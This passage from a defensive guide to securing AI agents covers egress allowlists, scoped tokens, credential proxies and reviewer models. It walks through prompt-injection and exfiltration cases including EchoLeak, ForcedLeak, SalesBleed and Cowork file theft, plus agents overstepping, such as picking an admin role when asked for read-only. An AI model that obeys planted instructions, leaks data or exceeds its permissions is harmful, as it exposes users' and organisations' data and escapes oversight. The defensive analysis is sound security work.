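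Nobody can approve every call to the model, so a person approves the arrangement with the model provider once, for a stated set of data.

The table covers only the data. The action's risk tier also counts, and the stricter requirement applies. Posting the conference programme on a public forum discloses nothing confidential, but it may need approval because it is a statement in the company's name. The table also does not account for whom the data is about. An agent could send a speaker the details of their own fee without approval if software checks that the address belongs to the speaker.

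Suppose a speaker with a nut allergy is coming to the conference dinner. The allergy is health data and the hotel is a known outsider, so by default the agent needs approval to share it. If the agent instead asks for one nut-free meal without giving a name, the message counts as internal data and needs no approval. That works for a dinner of forty, but if the speaker is dining alone, the hotel can tell who has the allergy even without the name.

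## Limiting the tools, credentials and network destinations an agent can use

An agent may not follow a data-sharing table, even one written clearly into its instructions. The model may misread the table, lose track of it during a long task, or follow instructions in a stranger's email instead. Limits set outside the model, in the connector, the account or the network, are more dependable because they apply whatever the model does.

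Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction for the company's coding agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. Over 25 repeats, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. The model's own defences found nothing suspicious because the instruction came from its legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the outgoing request, or keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them, would have stopped the attack.

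### Why OpenAI limits the sink

According to OpenAI, a defender can stop an attack by removing either its source or its sink, the dangerous capability. Blocking the source requires recognising malicious text, and OpenAI reports that filters built for this usually miss fully developed attacks. One attack from 2025 was written as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and worked in half of test runs. OpenAI compares detecting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

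Limiting what an agent can do reduces the harm from deception, even when no one detects it. OpenAI's example is a support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps how much each customer can receive.

OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an agent that a human in its position would face. This is a good starting point but probably a minimum, because an agent may try things that few people would, as in the gym incident.

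### Removing single verbs from a connector

A connector usually offers several actions, such as read, draft, send and delete. Clinton reports that administrators of Anthropic's business products can switch off individual actions for the whole organisation or for one role. For example, an agent could be allowed to search a mailbox but not delete messages from it.

Removing an action such as "delete" from an agent's tools stops both attacks and mistakes that would use that tool, but other routes may remain open. Clinton warns that an agent with access to an engineer's browser or command line could delete something that way instead. Similarly, if the software hides "send" from the model but the connector's token still permits sending, any other program that gets hold of the token can send. Where the service offers a narrower token, it is better to remove the action from both the agent's tools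 and the token's permissions.

How much a restriction limits an agent's usefulness depends on which action it blocks. The hotel agent never needs to delete mail, so removing that ability doesn't affect its work. If it can draft messages but not send them, somebody has to open and send each one. That is bearable for ten messages a day, but doing it for two hundred defeats the purpose of using an agent.

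### Giving the agent its own identity and tokens

At first, the hotel agent used the events manager's own account, so the mail system's log could not show which of them had sent a message, and disabling the account to stop the agent would also have locked out the manager.

Giving the agent a separate identity solves both problems. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* summarises Anthropic's advice that this identity should rest on cryptography, because anyone can forge a simple label. The new account starts with no access, so somebody has to grant each permission. This adds some administration, but it also makes it less likely that the agent will be given access to something like the payroll folder by accident.

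An agent's tokens should grant limited access and expire quickly. According to Pomerium, the guide treats a permanent API key as a known gap, even if the company replaces it regularly. Tokens that expired within an hour would have forced the hacker in the Drift theft to keep stealing new ones. Claude Cowork gives each session its own token with reduced access, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own token.

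Short-lived tokens do not help when a planted instruction fools the agent, because the agent then misuses a token that is still valid. Anthropic's guide offers a useful test for any control, which is whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* applies that test to the guide's own advice and finds that short-lived tokens only make an attack tedious. Limiting what a token permits works better, because if a token does not allow changes to bank details, neither an attacker nor a fooled agent can use it to make them.

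Short-lived tokens can also interrupt a long task. Something then has to renew them, and whatever does the renewing becomes worth stealing.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files and a restricted network connection. If a credential is inside the sandbox, a planted instruction can make the agent read it and send it away.

A credential proxy keeps credentials outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, adds the credential and forwards the request. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends this design, and Clinton says Cowork uses it for connectors in remote sessions.

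The proxy prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. If the credential permits refunds, a fooled agent can still request one, and the proxy will add the credential. The credential's permissions therefore still need to be narrow.

Using a proxy to add credentials to an agent's requests mostly makes extra work for engineers. Programs normally encrypt their traffic, so the proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a credential, and engineers must set up the agent's environment to trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, they can build a tool for each service and have it make the authenticated call from outside the sandbox.

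### Forcing traffic through an allowlist

An egress proxy checks the destination of each outgoing request and blocks any that is not on an allowlist. This works only if programs cannot bypass the proxy. Many setups tell programs to use the proxy, but Anthropic notes that some programs ignore the setting and connect directly. A forced proxy prevents this because the sandbox has no network connection except a channel to the proxy.

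Even when an agent's traffic must go through a proxy, code might still reach a site that is not on the allowed list. Anthropic warns of this risk in its sandbox software, which by default checks the name of the site a program requests but does not look inside the encrypted traffic. Preventing this requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

The main drawback of an allowlist is that it restricts access to the open web. It suits an agent that uses six known services, but the hotel agent would be of little use if someone had to approve every hotel's website first. Splitting its work between sessions helps, because only the session that can access the mailbox then needs an allowlist.

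Isolation has other drawbacks. In gVisor, a well-established sandbox, work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Isolation also hides the agent from the security team. Anthropic's customers found that their monitoring software could not see inside Cowork because the barrier around the agent also kept the software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

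A contained agent needs less supervision. When Anthropic gave its coding agent a sandbox with no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

### The argument that allowlisting is the strongest control

Clinton calls egress allowlisting the strongest control against prompt injection. An attacker who has fooled an agent still has to get the data out. Clinton argues that if the agent can reach only destinations the organisation chose, "there is nowhere attacker-controlled to send anything".

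Clinton is describing a control that Anthropic sells, but a team at eBay has tested the idea separately. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent on a small open model and asked it to summarise web pages that contained instructions to send out a secret from the agent's context. The agent sent the secret in 88% of 480 runs, and in 95% of those cases its answer to the user looked harmless. The team then took one version of the attack that had always succeeded and tried it 30 times against each defence.

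| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| An instruction never to obey web pages | 67% |
| Both labels and instruction | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |

The agent still followed the planted instruction and tried to send the secret in every run, but the allowlist blocked every request.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was clearly off the allowlist, which was almost certain to block it. Newer models also resist injection better than the one they tested, so the other defences would look stronger with a newer model. There is little other research. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to secure coding agents, lists only one paper in its category for network egress control.

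Clinton's argument is also only about data leaving. An allowlist will not stop an agent from deleting a shared folder or paying a false invoice through a service on the list.

### How data can leave through a permitted destination

Even for theft, the argument holds only if no attacker can receive data at a permitted destination. That condition failed in several cases from 2025 and 2026.

#### Permitted services that relay requests

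EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* (2025) how an outsider could have exploited it with one email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The chat window loaded images automatically, but only from an allowlist of domains. One of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it could pass the data on to the attacker.

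The security company Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

A similar flaw, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the employee had to click a link this time and the relay was Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Copilot's allowlist covered every address under Bing's domain, including an image search that fetched pictures from other sites. Microsoft fixed this flaw too, and again found no evidence of misuse.

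#### A trusted domain that had expired

The ForcedLeak vulnerability affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. An outsider could plant instructions in a sales enquiry. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry, the agent could collect customer data and send it out. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce had let a domain expire that its controls still trusted, so an attacker could have registered the domain and received the data there.

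Salesforce recovered the domain. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* reports that on 8 September 2025, six weeks after learning of the flaw, the company began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce called the list a "crucial defense-in-depth control".

A year later, researchers at the security company Zenity bypassed it. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that their attack, SalesBleed, also began with a sales enquiry but sent data out through the domain name system (DNS). Before connecting to a site, a computer looks up the site's numerical address in DNS, and the name it looks up can carry data to whoever runs that domain. A list applied only to links or connections can miss this. Salesforce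 fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026.

#### Services where anyone can have an account

Claude Cowork's allowlist has to include Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor exploited this. A planted file supplied the attacker's key for that API, and the agent used it to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API was a permitted destination.

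Google's coding tool Antigravity had a simpler weakness. Willison points out that its browser's default allowlist included a public site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* reports that data could also leave a sandbox through GitHub and npm, two services that programmers use to share code.

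#### What to ask about each domain

A permitted domain is safe only if no attacker can receive data there. Anthropic drew much the same lesson from the Cowork case and now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because it permits everything that the listed domains can do. For each domain on the list, a reviewer can ask:

- Can outsiders open an account, post or upload there?
- Does any service on the domain fetch or redirect to other addresses?
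- Who owns the domain, and when does the registration expire?
- Does the entry cover more of the domain than the agent uses?

Few large public platforms pass the first of these questions, so Clinton's claim is most convincing for an agent that needs a few private services.

The chat window needs its own network restrictions, separate from the allowlist on the agent's sandbox. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser sent the request when it displayed the answer, so a proxy around the sandbox would not have intercepted it. The simplest restriction is to load no outside images in the chat window.

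### Limiting recipients and call rates

Where an agent must use a shared platform, the next step is to limit who can receive data on it. Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic's coding agent sends code through another proxy, which the company says checks the destination repository and branch.

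For email, the equivalent is a list of permitted addresses that the mail system enforces and the agent must not be able to edit. If the hotel agent can update the file of speakers' addresses, and the mail system uses that file as its list, a planted instruction could get the agent to add the attacker as a speaker. This restriction causes some delay, because the agent cannot email a new speaker until a member of staff adds them.

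A rate limit caps the number of calls an agent can make, or the amount of data it can transfer, in a session or a day. It limits the damage from a repeated mistake, such as sending every speaker the wrong date. It offers less protection against theft, and the zero-trust guide counts rate limits as mere friction because a patient attacker can outlast them.

Caps on tool use can also help against leaks that look like normal traffic. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied backdoored models, which concealed stolen data in requests that seemed relevant to the task. It recommends an allowlist combined with a quota for each tool. Lan and colleagues showed that checking requests one at a time is not enough. When planted instructions told the agent to split the secret into four pieces, the share of runs whose first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. They suggest examining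 requests together and limiting the rate of requests per session.

The cap will sometimes get in the way of legitimate work. If the conference moves to another city, the agent may need to email everyone within an hour, so a named person should be able to raise the cap for the day.

### Fetching only addresses that are already public

An agent that browses widely needs a different kind of rule from a list of trusted sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company did not rely on such a list because a link to a trusted site may redirect elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

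OpenAI's rule applies to the exact address instead of the whole site. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, explores the public web as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, software checks whether it is in that record. An address in the record existed independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address isn't there, the software has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning.

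This rule blocks fewer useful pages than a short allowlist does, but it still blocks some. For example, a hotel site may create a new address for a single search, such as rooms for forty guests on 12 March, and no index is likely to contain that address.

OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak data through the address. The page may still contain false information or planted instructions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an independent researcher's commentary, calls the rule a significant improvement but describes a remaining leak, which OpenAI's paper also acknowledges. An attacker who owns many public pages can assign a meaning to each one and read a message from which pages the agent opens. This is slow, but it could be enough to leak a six-digit login code. The commentary suggests stopping the agent from opening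 the same address twice in a session, and warns that a large company may not apply the rule in every product.

### Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that removes many of ChatGPT's sinks. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and it began reaching personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads.

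OpenAI says most users do not need this setting, which severely limits what an agent can do. With it on, the hotel agent could not check today's room prices or fill in a booking form. The setting suits someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to analyse sensitive documents.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes the setting's limits. A stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain planted instructions, which may distort the answer. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. In workspaces that an organisation manages, it does not automatically turn off connected apps, so administrators have to choose which ones to leave on.

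The help page also ranks app actions by risk, and its ranking would be useful for any agent. It rates every action by an untrusted app as high-risk, along with any write action whose effects an attacker might see. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk, as does writing where only trusted people can see the result. Adding a note to a private calendar is therefore safer than commenting on a document that outsiders can open.

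OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels mark features, such as network access in Codex, whose dangers the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. The labels do not block anything. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* states that these features fall outside the company's standard representations and warranties, which a reviewer should point out to whoever signs the contract. OpenAI may remove a label once it judges for itself that safeguards have improved enough, so the absence of a label is weak evidence that a feature is safe.

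### Testing that each limit is on

Much of the evidence for these limits comes from companies describing their own products. OpenAI's announcement of Lockdown Mode explains the design but gives no test results. Researchers who find flaws are more sceptical, though many work for firms that sell security products. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison (2026) welcomes Anthropic's article of the same name but complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

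A setting can also fail even when it is turned on. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that data could leave Rovo, an AI agent from the software company Atlassian, despite an organisation-wide control on web search. An organisation should therefore test each limit itself, using invented data and its own server in place of an attacker's.

| Limit | Test | Result if it works |
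|---|---|---|
| Removed verb | Request the action through the connector, then through any browser or command line the agent has | Both attempts fail |
| Separate identity | Have the agent change a test record, then disable its account | The log names the agent, and its user can still work |
| Short-lived, narrow token | Use a copy after it expires, and a fresh one for something outside its scope | The service refuses both |
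| Credential proxy | Search the sandbox's files and settings for the credential | The credential is not there |
| Egress allowlist | From inside the sandbox, try to reach the test server by name, by numerical address and through a redirect, and look up a name under its domain | Neither the server nor the domain's DNS records show anything |
| Recipient list | Write to an unlisted address, both directly and in copy | The mail system rejects both messages |
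| Rate limit | Reach a daily cap in one session, then open another | The second session cannot send more |

The tester should also confirm that a permitted request gets through, since most of these tests would pass if the network connection were simply broken. Checking which allowlist is in force is also useful. Pluto Security found in April 2026 that any program inside the sandbox of Anthropic's hosted agents could read the full list of permitted destinations, so a tester could compare it with the list the company had configured.

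When an agent runs on its provider's servers, the records of the server receiving its requests are better evidence of what it sent than the logs of the company using it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research in which a planted email made the agent send out data from the user's inbox. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

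## Checking an action before it runs: automated rules, model reviewers and human approval

An agent that is allowed to email speakers can send one the wrong thing even when its tools and destinations are limited. Software or a person therefore has to check the call after the model proposes it and before it runs. Software can apply fixed rules, trace where each value came from or ask a second model, and a person can decide any cases the software can't settle.

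### Fixed rules on the tool, the arguments and the recipient

The simplest check compares each call with a list of rules. The hotel agent might have these:

- Send an email if every recipient is on the speaker list and nothing is attached. Otherwise, hold it for approval.
- Hold any payment up to £2,000 for approval, and refuse anything larger.
- Refuse to share a folder.
- Hold any call that no other rule covers.

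Rules like these are fast and give the same result for the same input. A rule that compares two addresses still works even if a stranger's email misleads the agent, because the email's wording doesn't affect the comparison.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source checker that uses 170 such rules to allow a call, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. Two of its features are worth copying. If part of the checker fails, the call goes to review instead of running unchecked. The checker also rewrites disguised commands in plain form before applying the rules, because a rule that matches delete commands would miss one assembled from fragments. It gave the expected verdict in 95% of 300 test scenarios, but Yang wrote both the tests and the rules, so the checker would probably do worse on an unfamiliar system.

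The main weakness of fixed rules is that they cannot express many sensible policies. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the product's built-in permission controls. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the instructions, and human labelling suggested that the true share was lower. For example, no permission pattern can enforce "never commit secrets", because the patterns do not inspect what a file contains. The events company would have the same trouble with "tell speakers only their own fee", because a rule can check the address a message is sent to but not whose fee it mentions.

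### CaMeL: tracking where a value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, applies rules to both a value and its history. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A planning model reads the request, but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
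2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first step. It tags the email with its source and with who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the email, and therefore as untrusted.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

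Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The second model may follow it, but that model can only return an address and cannot add a step to the program. The planning model never receives the instruction. At worst, the second model returns the attacker's address as Bob's, which the policy catches in step 4. An earlier design by Willison separated the two models in the same way but lacked the tags and the policy, so the reminder would have gone to the attacker.

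The protection doesn't depend on any model detecting the attack, which is an advantage over most other defences. It can also improve privacy, because the second model's task is easy and a small model on the organisation's own machine may be good enough. The company that hosts the planning model would then never receive the email.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and that a strict policy produces many requests for approval. Because the planning model never reads the email, it can't plan for a request such as "do whatever the hotel asks for in its reply". A policy on recipients also doesn't stop the agent from sending false information to the right person.

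*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses another limitation of CaMeL, which checks each call only when the program reaches it. In the paper's example, a security team's agent needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the program reaches the disconnection, which may be after a long investigation. CaMeLoT maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the plan back to the planning model for repair before anything runs. It can also enforce rules about what must happen eventually, for instance that the agent resolves or escalates every ticket it opens. The map includes some paths that the program would never take, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan.

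### PROVISO: outside text may supply values but not change the objective

A strict rule against untrusted values would stop an agent from paying an invoice, because the amount comes from the supplier. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more workable principle, under which text from outside may supply the details of an action, but only the user or the operator may decide what the action is and whom it affects.

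In the PROVISO example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice states the amount but also contains an instruction to pay account C instead, and the agent proposes a payment to C. PROVISO compares this with an alternative, such as paying B or refusing to pay, and picks the option with the better expected outcome. The comparison is useful because blocking the payment also does harm, by leaving the supplier unpaid.

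PROVISO uses a small neural network that learns the principle from examples with known outcomes instead of applying it as a fixed rule, so it can make mistakes. Yan and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, using the open model Gemma 4 31B. Attacks succeeded in 0.28% of cases, and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks while under attack. With the next-best defence on completed tasks, the agent completed 83.4%, but 3.46% of attacks succeeded.

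This evidence for the principle is weaker than it seems. In the AgentDojo test, PROVISO chose between two complete attempts at each task, and the outside text was mixed into those attempts instead of being labelled separately. PROVISO also has to rehearse both attempts in a copy of the environment, which is not possible for a booking in a real hotel's system. Yan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to beat PROVISO, and they still recommend that a person confirm irreversible actions.

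A reviewer can use the principle without the software by writing down who may supply each part of a call.

| Action | Outside text may supply | Must come from the user or the organisation's records |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Amount, invoice number | The account to pay |
| Email a speaker | Room price, check-in time | The recipient and the purpose of the message |
| Pay a hotel deposit | Amount, booking reference | Which hotel, and the most it may cost |

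An attacker who cannot redirect a payment may still inflate it, so the amount needs a cap or a matching purchase order. If a supplier really has changed banks, a payment to it will fail the first check until someone confirms the new account.

### A second model that judges the action

Some judgements need an understanding of what the user wanted, so several companies now have a second model review each action. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

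1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and reverse them later.
2. For everything else, a reviewing model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks again and reasons through the case before it decides.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

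The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. This can leave the reviewer without information it needs. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer cannot determine whose job that is.

Anthropic measured the reviewer's errors on three sets of actions. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had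 said as permission.

#### An independent test with vague requests

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in three coding products and found much higher error rates. They used 128 software-maintenance tasks from a benchmark that is deliberately vague about what the agent may touch. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without mentioning that some of the files belong to a colleague. The researchers then added a sentence to each request to state the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

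| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% |

The first column is a little unfair to the reviewers, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A person with the same information would also have had to guess. But users do make vague requests, and a stronger reviewing model did not solve the problem. With the stronger model, Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many forbidden actions. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the model refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

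Stating the limits also cut wrongly blocked actions to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, which a company's own would not always be. Even so, adding such a sentence takes little work and has a large effect. The hotel agent's instructions could state that it may email people on the March speaker list about travel and rooms, and nobody else.

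Some errors remained because a reviewer let a small or reversible effect outweigh poor authorisation. Codex rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged that the effect would be small or reversible. An action should have to pass separate tests for permission and risk.

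#### Saving the legitimate part of a task

A reviewer that can only allow or block an action may stop the user's task along with the attack. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, found that existing reviewers detected an average of 58.6% of injection attacks, and that the agent rarely finished the legitimate task afterwards. Their own reviewer, TRIAD, can also tell the agent which part of the plan to drop and let it try again. Across four models, TRIAD cut the average attack success rate from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised task completion from 28.5% to 68.6%.

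For the hotel agent, this would mean dropping an unexpected recipient from an email and still sending the speaker the dates. Retries need a limit, because each one gives a misled agent another chance to find wording that passes.

### Attacks designed to beat the defence

Developers of many published defences report that almost no attacks succeed, but often they tried only a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used software that proposed an attack, observed the result, and revised the attack until it worked. They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and, according to Willison, a $20,000 prize fund.

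Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. Ten of the twelve were meant to stop prompt injection, and they fall into four groups:

- **Prompts.** Two defences marked the trusted text or repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- **Training.** A model that its developers had trained to resist injection went from 2% to 96%.
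- **Filters.** Four products scan text for signs of an attack. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.
- **Hidden tests.** One defence runs the agent a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious repeats. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this method and 95% with it.

The human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario. On a subset that allowed a comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69%.

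These attackers had advantages that a stranger with an email account lacks. They could try many times, and against the filters they saw a confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The results are mainly a reason to be cautious about vendors' figures. A buyer should ask who tried to break the product, whether they knew how it worked, and how long they had.

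None of the twelve was a fixed policy, a data-flow system like CaMeL, or a reviewer like the one in auto mode, which is never given the text that fooled the agent. Withholding that text should make a reviewer harder to attack, but the evidence is limited. The closest test was a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards, counting both the attacks Apollo shared and a set it kept back.

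### Injection rates for recent models

The same article reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or phished for a password.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
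|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with the reviewer | 0% |
| The same models, without it | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex's reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without it | 19.03% |

The reviewer clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Code's reviewer had almost nothing left to stop with the Claude models, so the 0% is little evidence of how good that reviewer is.

The comparison between the companies needs more caution. Anthropic paid for it, and the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. The attacks were carried over from an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to the models in the table. The Google DeepMind swarm showed that a model that resists carried-over attacks may still fall to new ones. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before the article appeared.

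### What error rates mean in daily use

A checker can fail by letting a harmful action through (a false negative) or by stopping a harmless one (a false positive). *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates of both errors for several checkers on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. The paper's system, TAS, gives each task a risk budget and rejects an action if its worst likely outcomes would exceed the remaining budget.

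The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete for any reason, not only because a checker raised a false alarm. This is why even an agent with no checker has a rate of 43%. The "false negative rate" is the share of attacks that succeeded. The table below uses these plainer descriptions and adds the paper's results for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

| Checker | GPT-4o: attacks succeeded | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-5.2: attacks succeeded | GPT-5.2: tasks completed |
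|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 56.7% | 6.8% | 76.9% |
| Progent | 46.5% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 76.9% |
| DRIFT | 15.8% | 30.6% | 5.1% | 41.5% |
| Firewall | 12.7% | 52.8% | 4.9% | 64.3% |
| AgentSentinel | 5.0% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| GuardAgent | 5.0% | 34.9% | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| TAS | 3.9% | 63.3% | 1.4% | 76.4% |

Suppose an agent based on GPT-5.2 handles 50 tasks a day. It would fail about 12 of them without a checker and about 43 with AgentSentinel. Staff would soon switch AgentSentinel off, even if it improved security. TAS looks much better, but it needs more than twice as much computing. Its developers also ran the comparison.

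The figures also depend heavily on how the checker is tested. DRIFT let through 5–16% of attacks here and caused the agent to fail many of its tasks. When Yan and colleagues ran DRIFT on the same benchmark with Gemma 4, 0.32% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 81% of its tasks under attack. A company should therefore measure a checker on its own agent before relying on a published rate.

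Because most actions are harmless, false alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is very low. Anthropic's figures are 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for misses. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer with those rates would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable when a block only makes the agent try another way, but worse if each block interrupts a person, who will learn that the alarm is usually wrong.

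### Who decides what needs approval

An action's risk tier determines whether a person must approve it. The Five Eyes agencies insist that designers or operators should set that requirement, not the agent. This matters because an agent is least likely to request approval in the cases that most need it. An agent misled by a planted instruction treats the attacker's request as part of its task, and an overeager agent treats the action as something the user wants.

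Anthropic describes two cases among its own staff in which a reviewing model stopped an agent's action. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control.

The approval requirement must also be stored where the agent cannot change it. Auto mode's default rules block an agent from editing its own permission settings. An agent may reasonably ask for more approvals than the rules require, but never fewer.

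### How carefully people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier figure was 93%. The high rate does not prove that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do seem to think when they have something substantial to judge. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

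Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

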